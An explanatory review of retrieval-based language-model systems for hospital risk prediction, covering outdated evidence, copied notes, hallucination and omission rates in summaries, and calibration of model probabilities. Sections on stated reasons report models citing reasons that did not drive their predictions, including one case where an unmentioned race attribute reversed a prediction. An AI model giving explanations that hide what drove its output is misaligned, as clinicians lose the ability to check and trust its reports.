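### An old result that outranks a new one

Suppose a system estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital on the second day of her admission. Her creatinine was 0.9 mg/dL eight months ago, which is normal, and 2.6 mg/dL yesterday, a sign of poor kidney function. The system searches her record for "kidney function and kidney disease". The old clinic note reads "Kidney function reviewed, creatinine 0.9, no sign of kidney disease" and has a similarity of 0.74 to the query. Yesterday's entry is only a test name and a number, and has a similarity of 0.48. If the prompt has room for only one of them, the model gets the old, normal result.

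If a patient's risk of death would be 20% with normal kidney function, but her kidney function is now poor enough to triple the odds, the estimate should be 43%, because the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75. If the model retrieves an old test result from before the decline, its estimate stays at 20%.

A filter that drops everything older than 30 days would remove the old note, but it would also remove her heart failure diagnosis from three years ago and her normal creatinine. Without that creatinine value, the model couldn't tell a sudden kidney injury from long-standing disease.

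A time-weighted score keeps old entries but ranks them lower. One version is

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × e^(−days / 180).

With α at 0.75, the old note scores 0.62 and yesterday's result 0.61, so the old note still wins. Lowering α to 0.6 reverses the order, with 0.55 for the old note and 0.69 for the new result. But yesterday's meal order, with a similarity of 0.30, now scores 0.58, while the heart failure diagnosis, with a similarity of 0.70, scores 0.42. (EHR-RAG's U-shaped time score reduces this loss by also favouring early entries.)

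Retrieving the latest value for each test finds the creatinine of 2.6 however the query is worded, but it misses the earlier 0.9 unless the software also keeps an older value for comparison. This rule can fail if the laboratory and a bedside analyser record the same test under different names. The latest value can also mislead, since creatinine falls after dialysis. The rule doesn't help with diagnoses or notes. It isn't enough for drugs, because the latest entry may be a prescription that a doctor cancelled by telephone.

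### How often outdated evidence causes errors

A similarity search can barely distinguish an outdated statement from a current one if they differ only in the value they give. In *StaleBench* (2026), a test built on facts from the public database Wikidata, the search returned the outdated version 53% of the time, about what chance would give.

*MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval from hospital records with 188 multiple-choice questions about 91 MIMIC-IV patients, who had an average of 2,125 laboratory results each. With ordinary RAG, the language model Qwen 3.6-35B correctly answered only 29% of the questions that required finding a fact in a long history. Outdated evidence caused 54% of RAG's errors, and missed evidence caused 44%.

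A patient's most recent clotting time was 38.6 seconds, but three systems asked for it returned 102.8 seconds, including one that put the raw record in the prompt. The 102.8 figure was a real result from earlier in the same admission, so a filter that removed results older than 30 days would have kept it. A rule that selects the latest value would have found the right answer without a language model.

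The team also added 20 outdated laboratory values and 100 facts from other specialties to each record, keeping the questions and correct answers the same. RAG's accuracy fell from 54.2% to 20.8%. Every accuracy in this experiment is a multiple of 1/24, so the test probably had only 24 questions, or a small multiple of that. With 24 questions, RAG went from 13 correct answers to five. The experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the outdated values, because the team added the irrelevant facts at the same time.

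Chan and colleagues' system, MedCache, stayed at 70.8%. It gives each fact a period of validity and removes expired facts before the search. But this approach did worse on two other sets of questions, about notes without planted distractions, where its accuracy was 63% and 44%, compared with 75% and 82% when the model was given everything.

### Planting a misleading estimate

The questions in these tests can be answered with facts already in the record. No one appears to have published an experiment in which they added an old laboratory result, or a drug the patient no longer takes, to the retrieved context of a risk prediction system and measured how much the prediction changed.

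The closest study to this question is Zeng and Zhang's *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), which inserted an earlier risk estimate into the prompt. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the risk of ventilation within 24 hours for 2,000 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, half of whom later needed a ventilator. They kept the current measurements the same but varied the earlier estimate from 10% to 90%. Moving it from the lowest value to the highest raised the new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points. The increase was 24.5 points when the model predicted the need for drugs that support blood pressure.

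The average error was 59 points when the planted figure pointed the wrong way, compared with 33 when it pointed the right way. An old note describing a patient as "high risk" might have a similar effect, although nobody has tested that. Qwen3-8B was also a very weak predictor here, with an AUROC of about 0.54. A model that gets little from the current measurements may rely more on an earlier estimate, so a better model's predictions might shift less.

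Warning the model in the prompt that the earlier estimate might be wrong or outdated reduced the estimate's influence by only 1.3 points, and the average error rose slightly. Zeng and Zhang also tried a rule that accepted the earlier estimate's influence only if new breathing measurements had changed in the same direction. The rule's middle setting accepted that influence in 5.6% of predictions, and those were no more accurate on average than predictions made without the earlier estimate.

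### Copied notes and problem lists

Filtering or ranking records by date also fails when the date is misleading. If a doctor pastes Monday's assessment into Wednesday's note, the text is dated Wednesday, so a filter keeps it and a time-weighted score ranks it higher.

Stale and incomplete notes are common in at least one American intensive care unit. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, found that the copied share of trainee doctors' notes there rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer checked the copied text in 173 notes against sources such as drug administration records and radiology reports, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. Most were omissions, such as an antibiotic missing from the plan. Another 58 were statements that had stopped being true. For example, one note still described a patient's oxygen measure as improving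 and listed a plan to stop dobutamine, a heart drug, after the measure had fallen and staff had restarted the drug.

The reviewer didn't check typed text, so the study can't show that copying produces more errors than typing. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a review of text analysis in intensive care, cites an audit that found a somewhat lower error rate, with errors in 58% of the notes that had copied content.

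Copying can also make one observation look like several. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* found that 45.9% of duplicated text came from a note by a different author. Five retrieved passages signed by three doctors may therefore all come from one examination. Software could keep only the earliest copy with its original date, but this could discard evidence that the observation still held later, because doctors sometimes paste a sentence after checking that it is still true.

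Repeated text also takes up space in the prompt. Sahoo, Bharti and Sasidharan argue in *Temporal Evidence Allocation for Longitudinal Clinical Retrieval* (2026) that searches of cancer records keep returning the original diagnosis and can miss a relapse that appears in only one report. When they searched three-month windows separately for 20 patients, GPT-5 filled in 54% of the dates in a treatment timeline, up from 39%. But the windows supplied about ten times as many entries, and they had no expert timelines to check the dates against. In a five-patient pilot that kept the number of entries fixed, covering more of the record did not reliably produce more dates.

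Problem lists, which are supposed to show a patient's main diagnoses, seem to omit conditions more often than they include false ones. *Accuracy of the electronic health record's problem list in describing multimorbidity* checked the lists of emergency patients with heart failure against a full chart review. For the ten most common groups of conditions, sensitivity ranged from 28.6% for obesity to 80.8%, while specificity was at least 96.7%.

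Such omissions can ruin a risk score. Daskivich and colleagues (2018), in *Electronic Health Record Problem Lists*, studied 1,596 men with prostate cancer at two veterans' hospitals. Talby (2026), in *Risk scores built on diagnosis codes alone stopped predicting death*, reports their finding that the problem lists contained 23% of heart failure cases and 46% of diabetes cases. The team calculated each man's Charlson score, which adds up points for serious illnesses, from the notes and again from the lists. With scores from the notes, ten-year mortality from causes other than prostate cancer rose from 41% at a score of zero to 83% at three or more, but with scores from the lists it was 55% at zero and 58% at three or more. The men were diagnosed with cancer between 1998 and 2004, so their lists may be worse than today's.

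None of these figures shows how many listed problems had resolved. A chart can show that a patient had pneumonia without showing that she still has it. *Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record* describes the build-up of inactive problems as a known fault, but doesn't measure its effect on predictions.

### Missing and conflicting results

A prompt with no lactate result looks the same whether nobody ordered the test, the laboratory is still processing it, or the search missed a result that is in the record. Clinicians often don't order the test because they aren't worried about the patient, whereas a pending test suggests that someone was concerned.

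In *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) tested whether language models infer anything from missing tests. They gave four Qwen-3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the laboratory results of 500 heart patients in intensive care and asked for each patient's risk of dying in hospital. They scored the answers by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% for every patient scores 0.69.

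The 14-billion-parameter model had a log-loss of 0.533 when missing tests were left out and 0.534 when they were marked "Not measured" (lower is better). Asking the model to consider what the gaps might mean worsened the log-loss to 0.568. Telling it that doctors may skip a test because the patient is stable improved the log-loss to 0.426, and this explanation helped all four models. The explanation may simply have lowered the risk estimates for all patients, which improves log-loss if the estimates were too high. The main results don't include an AUROC, which would show whether the ranking of patients improved.

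Telling a model to treat a missing result as a sign that the patient is stable could be dangerous in a retrieval system, because the search may have missed a high lactate. The software should at least check the order list to distinguish tests that were never ordered or are still pending from results that the search failed to retrieve.

Conflicting entries need a similar check against the source. Grattan and colleagues' reviewer gave the drug administration record priority over the doctor's note, and a retrieval system could do the same. Some apparent conflicts are harmless. For example, *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026), which tests whether models can match notes to coded data, counts a prescription as consistent if it ended early because the patient went home. Reference texts can also disagree. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) tested five language models on medicine information and research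 abstracts from different years, and concluded that similarity alone is not a safe basis for choosing documents.

### Reasoning about dates, and declining to answer

Even when the prompt contains the right entries, a model can answer with data from the wrong period. *TIMER* (Cui, Unell and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real Stanford records, using questions written by another language model. When asked about a patient's weight over the past year, Llama 3.1-8B reported a rise from 61.9 to 68 kg, but that rise happened in 2021, and by January 2023 the weight had fallen to 64 kg. In a system that treats weight loss as a warning sign, this mistake would report a gain where there had been a loss.

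Llama answered 58% of the questions correctly, and 65% after training on similar questions from other patients. Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 67% to 69% with the same training. These are small, older models, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. In an earlier test by clinicians, 55% of the questions concerned the last quarter of the patient's timeline, so a model could do well on it without handling older entries reliably.

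Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, compared five ways of choosing what goes into the prompt, using 1,000 questions about 100 patients. Of these questions, 286 had no supported answer because they contained a false premise. The histories were synthetic conversations derived from MIMIC-IV, and the four models had only three to nine billion parameters. Each method had a limit of 7,000 tokens, except the one that used the full history.

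Mistral-7B produced a valid reply to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when given the full history, so the right-hand columns show the averages without it. All figures are percentages of correct responses. For an unanswerable question, the correct response was to reject the premise or decline to answer.

| Context | Answerable, four models | Unanswerable, four models | Answerable, without Mistral | Unanswerable, without Mistral |
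|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 44.8 | 14.8 | 57.4 | 14.0 |
| Latest sessions | 44.3 | 30.7 | 40.2 | 21.2 |
| Retrieved passages | 61.9 | 28.7 | 60.0 | 22.0 |
| Retrieved facts | 50.2 | 33.5 | 47.7 | 23.9 |
| Passages and facts | 63.1 | 30.9 | 61.8 | 25.4 |

Retrieving both passages and facts gave the best results on answerable questions. It beat using the full history by 18 points, but much of that lead came from Mistral's failures, and excluding Mistral reduces it to four points. Using only the latest sessions worked well only when the evidence was recent. With this method, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 84% when the evidence was in the last few sessions to 36% when it was at least 21 sessions back.

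No method made the models good at declining unanswerable questions. Qwen3-8B with passages and facts answered 66% of the answerable questions correctly, but it correctly handled only four of the 143 unanswerable questions that spanned several admissions. The grading is approximate, since the two language models that judged the answers agreed 79% of the time. Even so, a high score on answerable questions doesn't show that a model will decline to answer when the evidence is missing.

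Problems with the retrieved record are harder to detect in risk prediction because a model can write "15%" whether or not the search found the patient's kidney results. EHR-RAG instructs the model to answer "no" when the evidence is balanced, so a search that finds nothing on either side will produce a low-risk prediction. A hospital could have the software withhold the prediction if required results are missing or too old.

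### More information, more admissions

Adding correct information doesn't always improve a prediction. In *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation*, Yıldırım, Aykut and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether 221 emergency patients in Türkiye should go home, to a ward or to intensive care. All the patients had seen a lung specialist and had a chest scan. The team didn't use retrieval. They gave the model three versions of each case, each with more information than the last.

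| Input | Sensitivity for admission | Specificity | Correct admissions (of 173) | Needless admissions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, oxygen data and blood gases | 76.9% | 56.2% | 133 | 21 |
| With laboratory results | 86.1% | 37.5% | 149 | 30 |
| With laboratory results and scan findings | 91.9% | 20.8% | 159 | 38 |

"Needless" here means only that the doctors sent the patient home. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Admitting everyone would have been 78.3% accurate.

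With the fullest input, GPT-4o recommended 43 more admissions than with the shortest. Of these, 26 matched the doctors' decisions and 17 didn't. Picking 43 patients at random from the 67 it had recommended sending home with the shortest input would have produced about the same split. The extra information made the model recommend admission more often without improving its choice of patients.

The doctors' decisions may not always have been right. Of the 38 patients whom the doctors sent home but GPT-4o would have admitted, 11 came back within 14 days. That figure would support GPT-4o only if the return rate was lower among patients whom GPT-4o would also have sent home, and the article doesn't make that comparison.

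Zeng and Zhang found a similar imbalance in Qwen3-8B, a newer but much smaller model. When they made a patient's breathing measurements much worse, the model's risk estimate rose by 45 points on average. An equally large improvement lowered it by only 26. Some of the gap arose because estimates had more room to rise than to fall, but a difference remained after they adjusted for that. A search that mostly retrieves risk factors would probably push such a model towards predicting high risk for too many patients.

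## How often does the model invent or omit facts, and does that change the risk estimate?

A language model can introduce errors even when the record in its prompt is accurate and up to date. Researchers often call all of these errors hallucinations, but a hospital would need a different check for each kind. The following hypothetical examples concern our emergency patient.

| Error | Example | How to find it |
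|---|---|---|
| Inventing a fact about the patient | "She uses oxygen at home", when no entry mentions it | Compare the claim with her record |
| Omitting a fact | No mention of her two hospital stays in the past year | Read the record for what is missing |
| Misstating medical knowledge | "A breathing rate of 28 is normal at 71" | Check a reference text |
| Giving a reason that did not drive the prediction | "High risk because of low blood pressure", when a normal pressure gives the same estimate | Change the blood pressure and rerun |

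Retrieval can reduce invented facts and false medical claims, because the model can copy from a passage instead of filling a gap from its training. But the model may still misread the passage, or the passage may be wrong. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* cites a system whose hallucination rate fell from about 10% to about 3% when its developers made web-search checks mandatory, though responses became three to five times slower. Retrieval can also cause omissions, because a search leaves out most of the record by design. A passage printed beside a prediction shows where a claim came from, but not whether the claim affected the risk estimate.

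### Error rates in summaries

Almost all published error rates were measured on summaries of records, not on risk predictions. They still matter here because many systems summarise a patient's notes and then predict from the summary. In part of their cancer study, Zhan and colleagues had Qwen3-8B condense each discharge summary under six headings and then predict death from the condensed version. No clinician reviewed the condensed versions, and about 6% were cut off at the length limit.

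*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Each summary condensed one doctor's note of about 800 words, and the sample excluded patients who were later admitted. Two emergency medicine residents compared every summary with its note. They found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries, omissions of relevant information in 47% and statements that contradicted the note in 10%. GPT-4 produced error-free summaries for 33% of the visits, compared with 10% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

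A senior physician scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Three errors scored 4 or more, which means possible permanent harm. In the worst, GPT-4 filled a redacted gap with a diagnosis of vertigo probably caused by a stroke, but the patient had a migraine. The other two were omissions, one of a stroke alert and one of an eye-pressure reading.

The 42% overstates how often GPT-4 invented something that would matter to a risk estimate. Of its 48 hallucinations, 15 filled gaps left by software that removed identifying details, and a hospital's own notes don't have these gaps. Another 24 were follow-up arrangements or advice about when to return, much of it sensible but absent from the note. Excluding such errors raised the error-free share to 47%. The 64 omissions, which included a past blood clot in the lung, a current course of antibiotics and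 a repeat oxygen reading, are more worrying for prediction.

### Why one study reports 1.5% and another 42%

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. The lowest rate matches the one in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). That study tested GPT-4, mostly on notes it wrote from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. In 18 experiments with 25 notes each, reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%.

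All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the experiments started from the prompts in the company's product, so the authors had a commercial interest in low error rates. Outside doctors labelled the errors, but the company's senior clinicians had the final say.

Most of the gap between 1.47% and 42% comes from counting sentences instead of documents:

sentences per note = 12,999 / 450 = 28.9

chance of at least one hallucination in a note = 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^28.9 = 0.35

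If the 191 hallucinations had been spread at random across the 450 notes, about 35% of the notes would have contained at least one. The true share can't be above 42% (191/450), and it was probably below 35% because the hallucinations clustered. In one experiment, which produced 54 of the hallucinations, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. A comparable prompt without the extraction step produced nine hallucinations in the same number of notes. Many prediction systems include a similar extraction step, and their developers can't assume that it is harmless.

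The omission rate of 3.45% similarly looks low because its denominator is every sentence in the transcripts, including those that no doctor would write down. The 1,712 omissions come to 3.8 per note. Reviewers judged that 286 of them, or roughly two for every three notes, could change the diagnosis or treatment.

Asgari and colleagues got much better results from their best prompts. With one prompt, 25 notes contained three hallucinations and no major omissions. But they had refined the prompts on the same consultations, so the error rate would probably be higher on new ones.

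Hallucination rates also depend on how hallucination is defined. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict criteria wrongly count clinical inference as hallucination. That objection is fair for notes that a doctor will read, but a strict definition makes more sense for risk prediction, where a summary that turns "fever and breathlessness" into "probable pneumonia" gives the predictor what looks like extra evidence.

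### What newer models leave out

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and more recent tests find fewer outright inventions but many omissions. Several of these tests involve tools in daily use. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, which lets Stanford staff ask questions about a patient's record. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) covers a ten-week trial of a separate tool that drafts discharge summaries. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports comments from ten physicians on summaries produced inside their record software. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for omissions and tests it on summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

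| Source | Material | Invented or wrong | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 719 summaries | 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary | Not counted |
| Stanford | Physicians' feedback on 100 summaries | Hallucinations 2%, inaccuracies 20% | 25% |
| Chart review study | 147 sets of feedback | 5 hallucinations | 46 |
| Lin and colleagues | 25 summaries | Not counted | 5.6 per summary |

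The omission figures differ so much partly because the search for omissions was more thorough in some studies than in others. Physicians in the Stanford trial reported what they noticed while working, whereas Lin and colleagues searched for omissions deliberately. They trained a model on 5,000 admissions to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician would carry into a summary. For each new summary, the software listed any of the 100 highest-ranked sentences that the summary didn't cover, and two physicians reviewed the top ten. The 5.6 figure includes any omission that either physician confirmed, which is a lenient standard, but they reviewed at most ten candidates per summary and so could have missed others.

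The inaccuracies may be the bigger problem for prediction, because a risk estimate depends heavily on dates and values. In ChatEHR's pilot, the errors were mostly about the order of events, numerical values such as laboratory results, who had done what, and the overall plan of care. In the chart review study, one summary changed a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe".

*Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT 5.3, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, on artificial records with a known list of findings. Even the best model missed about half of the relevant findings when it summarised a chart. The best F1 was 0.55, but seven physicians who did the task for 13 patients averaged only 0.05. The scoring evidently favours long lists, and much of what it counts as missing is probably detail that doctors leave out on purpose.

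Park and colleagues also tested how well a model performed when it had to find its own evidence. GPT 5.3 scored 0.196 for summaries when it worked step by step with the relevant chart supplied, and 0.142 when it had to search the record itself. But searching raised its score for listing the patient's diagnoses from 0.661 to 0.841. Retrieval therefore made omissions worse in summaries and better in diagnosis lists, with the same model and patients.

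Hallucination and omission rates are no lower for treatment advice, which is closer to prediction. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a single model advising on strokes had a hallucination rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5%. Dividing the work among several cooperating models lowered these to 20.6% and 24.5%. In one of the published cases, the model identified the relevant details but invented information that led to the wrong recommendation.

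### Planting a false detail

Researchers can also plant a false detail in a prompt and see whether the model builds on it. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review, cites a finding that models gave detailed responses to fabricated clinical inputs in up to 82% of cases. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describes simulated cases in which models often elaborated on the false information, though less often when the prompt included a warning.

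This resembles a false entry in the record more than a spontaneous hallucination. A model often cannot tell that a plausible entry is false, and a retrieval system presents the entry as evidence. Neither review reports the effect on a risk estimate. The nearest measurement is still Zeng and Zhang's experiment with planted risk estimates.

### Correct the error and run the prediction again

Many errors have no effect on the risk estimate. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which tested summaries of procedures to remove clots from the brain's arteries, 45% of the hallucinations concerned which side of the brain the blocked vessel was on. Writing "left" for "right" could be disastrous in surgery but make little difference to a predicted chance of death. Calling valve disease "severe" instead of "moderate" probably would change the prediction.

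The way to find out is to correct the error and run the prediction again:

1. Save the exact text that the model used, its settings and its estimate.
2. Have a clinician compare the text with the full record as it stood at the prediction time, and list each invented or omitted fact.
3. Correct one fact at a time, then all of them together, and leave everything else alone.
4. Make a control version that rewords a sentence without changing any facts.
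5. Run every version several times, because the same prompt can give different answers.
6. Record the change in predicted risk, and whether it crosses the threshold for action.

Suppose the summary omits our patient's two hospital stays and falsely states that she uses home oxygen. The estimates below are hypothetical, and each is an average over ten runs.

| Version of the summary | Predicted risk of intensive care |
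|---|---|
| Original | 30% |
| Reworded, same facts | 29% |
| Home oxygen removed | 24% |
| Hospital stays added | 38% |
| Both corrected | 31% |

Each error moves her estimate by six to eight points, much more than rewording does, but together they almost cancel out. A test that only compared the original with the fully corrected version would miss these individual effects. Increases and decreases can also cancel out across a group of patients. A study should therefore report the average absolute change in the estimate, the share of patients who cross the threshold, and the AUROC and Brier score before and after correction.

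The rewording control is essential because wording alone can change a model's accuracy. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared triage advice on differently worded versions of the same cases, keeping only cases where most clinicians gave the same verdict on both versions. On one question, a Qwen model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 67.1% when the case used more colourful language. On another, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the tone was uncertain.

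*Multimodal Cancer Modeling in the Age of Foundation Model Embeddings* (2025) checked 40 model-written summaries of cancer patients' reports, corrected 24 by hand and predicted survival again. The corrections did not change how the system sorted patients by risk. This is mildly reassuring, but the errors were minor and 24 summaries are very few. The predictions also came from a conventional survival model, not the language model. The survival model used an embedding of each summary, and a small edit may barely change an embedding even when it changes an important number.

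Zhan and colleagues provide indirect evidence from far more patients, because Qwen3-8B ranked patients by risk almost as well from its own unchecked summaries as from the full notes. Errors in the summaries could still have greatly changed the estimates for individual patients.

Summaries may lose more information in other settings. In *Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction*, Yoon, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a language model summarise psychiatric records several times, instructing it to focus on different aspects. Combining the summaries improved readmission predictions in data from four hospitals, which suggests that any one summary had left out useful information.

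Researchers can also study the effects of errors by editing a correct record. *DeVisE* (2025) does this with intensive-care notes, changing details such as vital signs and testing how models' predictions of death and length of stay respond. Zeng and Zhang found a lopsided response when they edited breathing measurements, so an invented deterioration might do more damage than an invented recovery.

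None of these experiments covers the full problem. Researchers would need to test a retrieval system that predicts risk on a few hundred real patients, removing the facts it invented and adding those it omitted, then report how far the risk estimates moved.

### Do the stated reasons match what moved the prediction?

The same method can test whether the reason a model gives for its estimate affected that estimate. If a model attributes a high risk to low blood pressure, replacing the blood pressure with a normal value should lower the estimate. *ClinicRealm* asked experts whether the model's reasoning was sound, but their judgment can't show this, because a model may give a sensible reason that didn't affect its estimate.

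Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The team then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The score for a question was

faithfulness = concepts whose removal changed the answer / concepts cited.

The average was 0.233, so removing a cited concept usually left the answer unchanged. Removing cited symptoms changed the answer least often, at 19%. In one case about a newborn, removing an abnormal heart vessel changed the answer, but removing the facial features the model had also cited did not.

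This doesn't show that 77% of the reasons were false, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model that uses all of them can still reach the answer when one is removed. That may also explain why correct answers scored lower than wrong ones (0.21 versus 0.40), since a model with good grounds for an answer is less likely to change it.

Random variation is also a problem. When the team repeated the unedited questions, the least consistent model, OpenBioLLM, departed from its usual answer 27% of the time. If the team used the same settings for both tests, nearly all of its faithfulness score of 0.28 could be noise. It is also unclear what the team removed from the newborn's case, because one of the concepts that counted as decisive, DiGeorge syndrome, was the model's own diagnosis and doesn't appear in the case as printed.

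*SAE-Audit* (2026) uses a better control. Two language models read 250 clinical-trial protocols, predicted whether each trial would be completed and how many patients it would enrol, and quoted up to five passages as evidence. The researchers compared deleting the quoted passages with deleting random passages of the same number and length. They also kept only the quoted passages, which should preserve the prediction if the explanation is faithful.

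Deleting the quoted evidence moved the language models' predictions in the expected direction for 68% to 74% of trial protocols. For a simpler predictor, whose explanation comes directly from its own weights, the figure was 76% to 79%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 23% from the exam questions, because the trial-protocol test removed all the quoted evidence at once and counted any shift in the expected direction, while Bolla and colleagues removed one concept and required a different answer. The trial-protocol test suits risk estimates better because they are numbers.

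*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help people predict what the models will do, but it includes a case where Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that someone earned over $50,000 and gave the person's occupation as the main reason. Changing the person's race and marital status, which the explanation hadn't mentioned, reversed the prediction. An explanation of a patient's risk could hide the influence of race from a doctor in the same way.

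A doctor might instead ask the model what would have to change for it to predict low risk. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested such answers on tables of data. The suggested changes usually reversed the prediction but were much larger than necessary. For example, the model might answer that a patient with a systolic pressure of 135 would have been low-risk at 110, when 130 would have been enough to change its prediction. Software can find that threshold by lowering the pressure a few points at a time and rerunning the prediction.

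## Can the model's probabilities be trusted, and are they repeatable?

Rerunning a prediction to find a threshold works only if the same record gives nearly the same estimate each time. A hospital that acts on the estimate also needs it to be well calibrated. Neither is guaranteed with a language model, which produces words that can be turned into a probability in several ways.

### Three ways to get a probability

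The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. The model then writes a number, such as "30%", in the same way that it writes the rest of its reply. This works with any model, even if the model reasons at length before answering.

Developers can instead ask for a yes-or-no answer and read the probability that the model gave to each word before choosing one, as Zhan and colleagues did in their cancer study. The same answer can take several forms, such as "Yes" and "yes". *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the words HIGH and LOW, adds up the variants of each. With q for these totals, the risk is

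p = q_yes / (q_yes + q_no).

If the variants of "yes" have a total probability of 0.27 for our emergency patient and the variants of "no" have 0.72, her estimated risk is 0.27 / 0.99, or about 27%. This method needs access to the model's word probabilities, which some vendors don't provide.

The last option is to run the prompt many times, with the model's randomness switched on, and count the answers. Nine "yes" replies out of 30 give 30%. The repeated runs use a lot of compute, and the estimate is coarse. If the long-run rate of "yes" replies is p, the standard error from n replies is √(p(1 − p) / n). With a rate of 10% and 30 replies, that is 5.5 percentage points, so the count can't reliably separate 5% from 15%.

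Word probabilities and counts both measure how strongly the model favours an answer, which may not match how often similar patients have the outcome. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) make this point about word probabilities in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, "next-word probability is not ...".

### What the comparisons found

*Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (Gu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that six open-weight models stated in their responses with the probabilities they assigned to the answer words. The word probabilities did better on nearly every test. The stated probabilities were mostly multiples of ten, and the models sometimes chose an answer while giving it a probability below 50%. But four of the five datasets held exam questions, and the fifth asked about facts such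 as smoking and marital status in patients' notes. A well-informed model can be sure of the answer to an exam question, but not of whether a patient with a 30% risk of death will die.

Later exam studies have the same limitation. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, GPT-4o's Brier score was nearly the same with word probabilities (0.09) as with stated confidence (0.10). *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* tested newer models and found that the most accurate were not always the best calibrated. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third for accuracy and first for calibration.

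*TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on an actual risk prediction, death in hospital, for 3,228 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III. When gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered without reasoning first, it stated the same number for 37% of patients, and seven numbers covered 75%. A hospital can't use these numbers to rank patients who share one. In contrast, the word probabilities took 1,375 different values.

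Reasoning removed this advantage. When gpt-oss-120b wrote out its reasoning before answering, the probability of its chosen answer never fell below 0.9998 for any patient. In 72% of cases the reasoning ended with a verdict, such as that the patient would probably die, and the next word only had to match it. This is a serious problem for systems like EHR-RAG, which write arguments before they predict. Counting answers over repeated replies avoids the problem, but it beat a single stated number only at around 30 replies per patient.

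Jang and colleagues therefore tested untrained models on two public datasets, using the probabilities written in the models' answers. The last column below shows the Brier score from predicting the average risk for every patient.

| Model | Task | AUROC | Brier | Brier, average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Death in hospital | 0.839 | 0.103 | 0.122 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Death in hospital | 0.812 | 0.185 | 0.122 |
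| TRIAGE, trained | Death in hospital | 0.873 | 0.089 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5.1 | Sepsis within 6 hours | 0.722 | 0.084 | 0.039 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Sepsis within 6 hours | 0.642 | 0.187 | 0.039 |
| TRIAGE, trained | Sepsis within 6 hours | 0.893 | 0.035 | 0.039 |

GPT-5.1's probabilities were useful for predicting death, but for sepsis, which occurred in only 4% of patients, they were much worse than predicting the average risk for every patient. A model that is well calibrated for one outcome may therefore be poorly calibrated for another.

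TRIAGE is a small model that Jang and colleagues trained on labelled patients. It writes an argument for each outcome without choosing between them, and software then reads the probability the model assigns to the answer word. Across five datasets, the average gap between predicted and observed rates was 18 percentage points after the first stage of training and 4 points after the second. The first stage used equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, which probably inflated the risk estimates.

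Untrained models can sometimes be fairly well calibrated. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested a language model's predictions of a complication that can follow bleeding around the brain. In the first of three phases, the calibration slope was 0.81 (ideally 1) and the intercept was −0.04 (ideally 0). A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. By the third phase the slope was 0.97, but the intercept had fallen to −0.35, so when the model predicted a 40% risk, the real risk was about 32%. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were between 0.183 and 0.189. The published sensitivity and precision imply that about 30% of patients had the complication, so predicting the average risk for everyone would have scored 0.21.

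### The same AUROC, but five times as many patients treated

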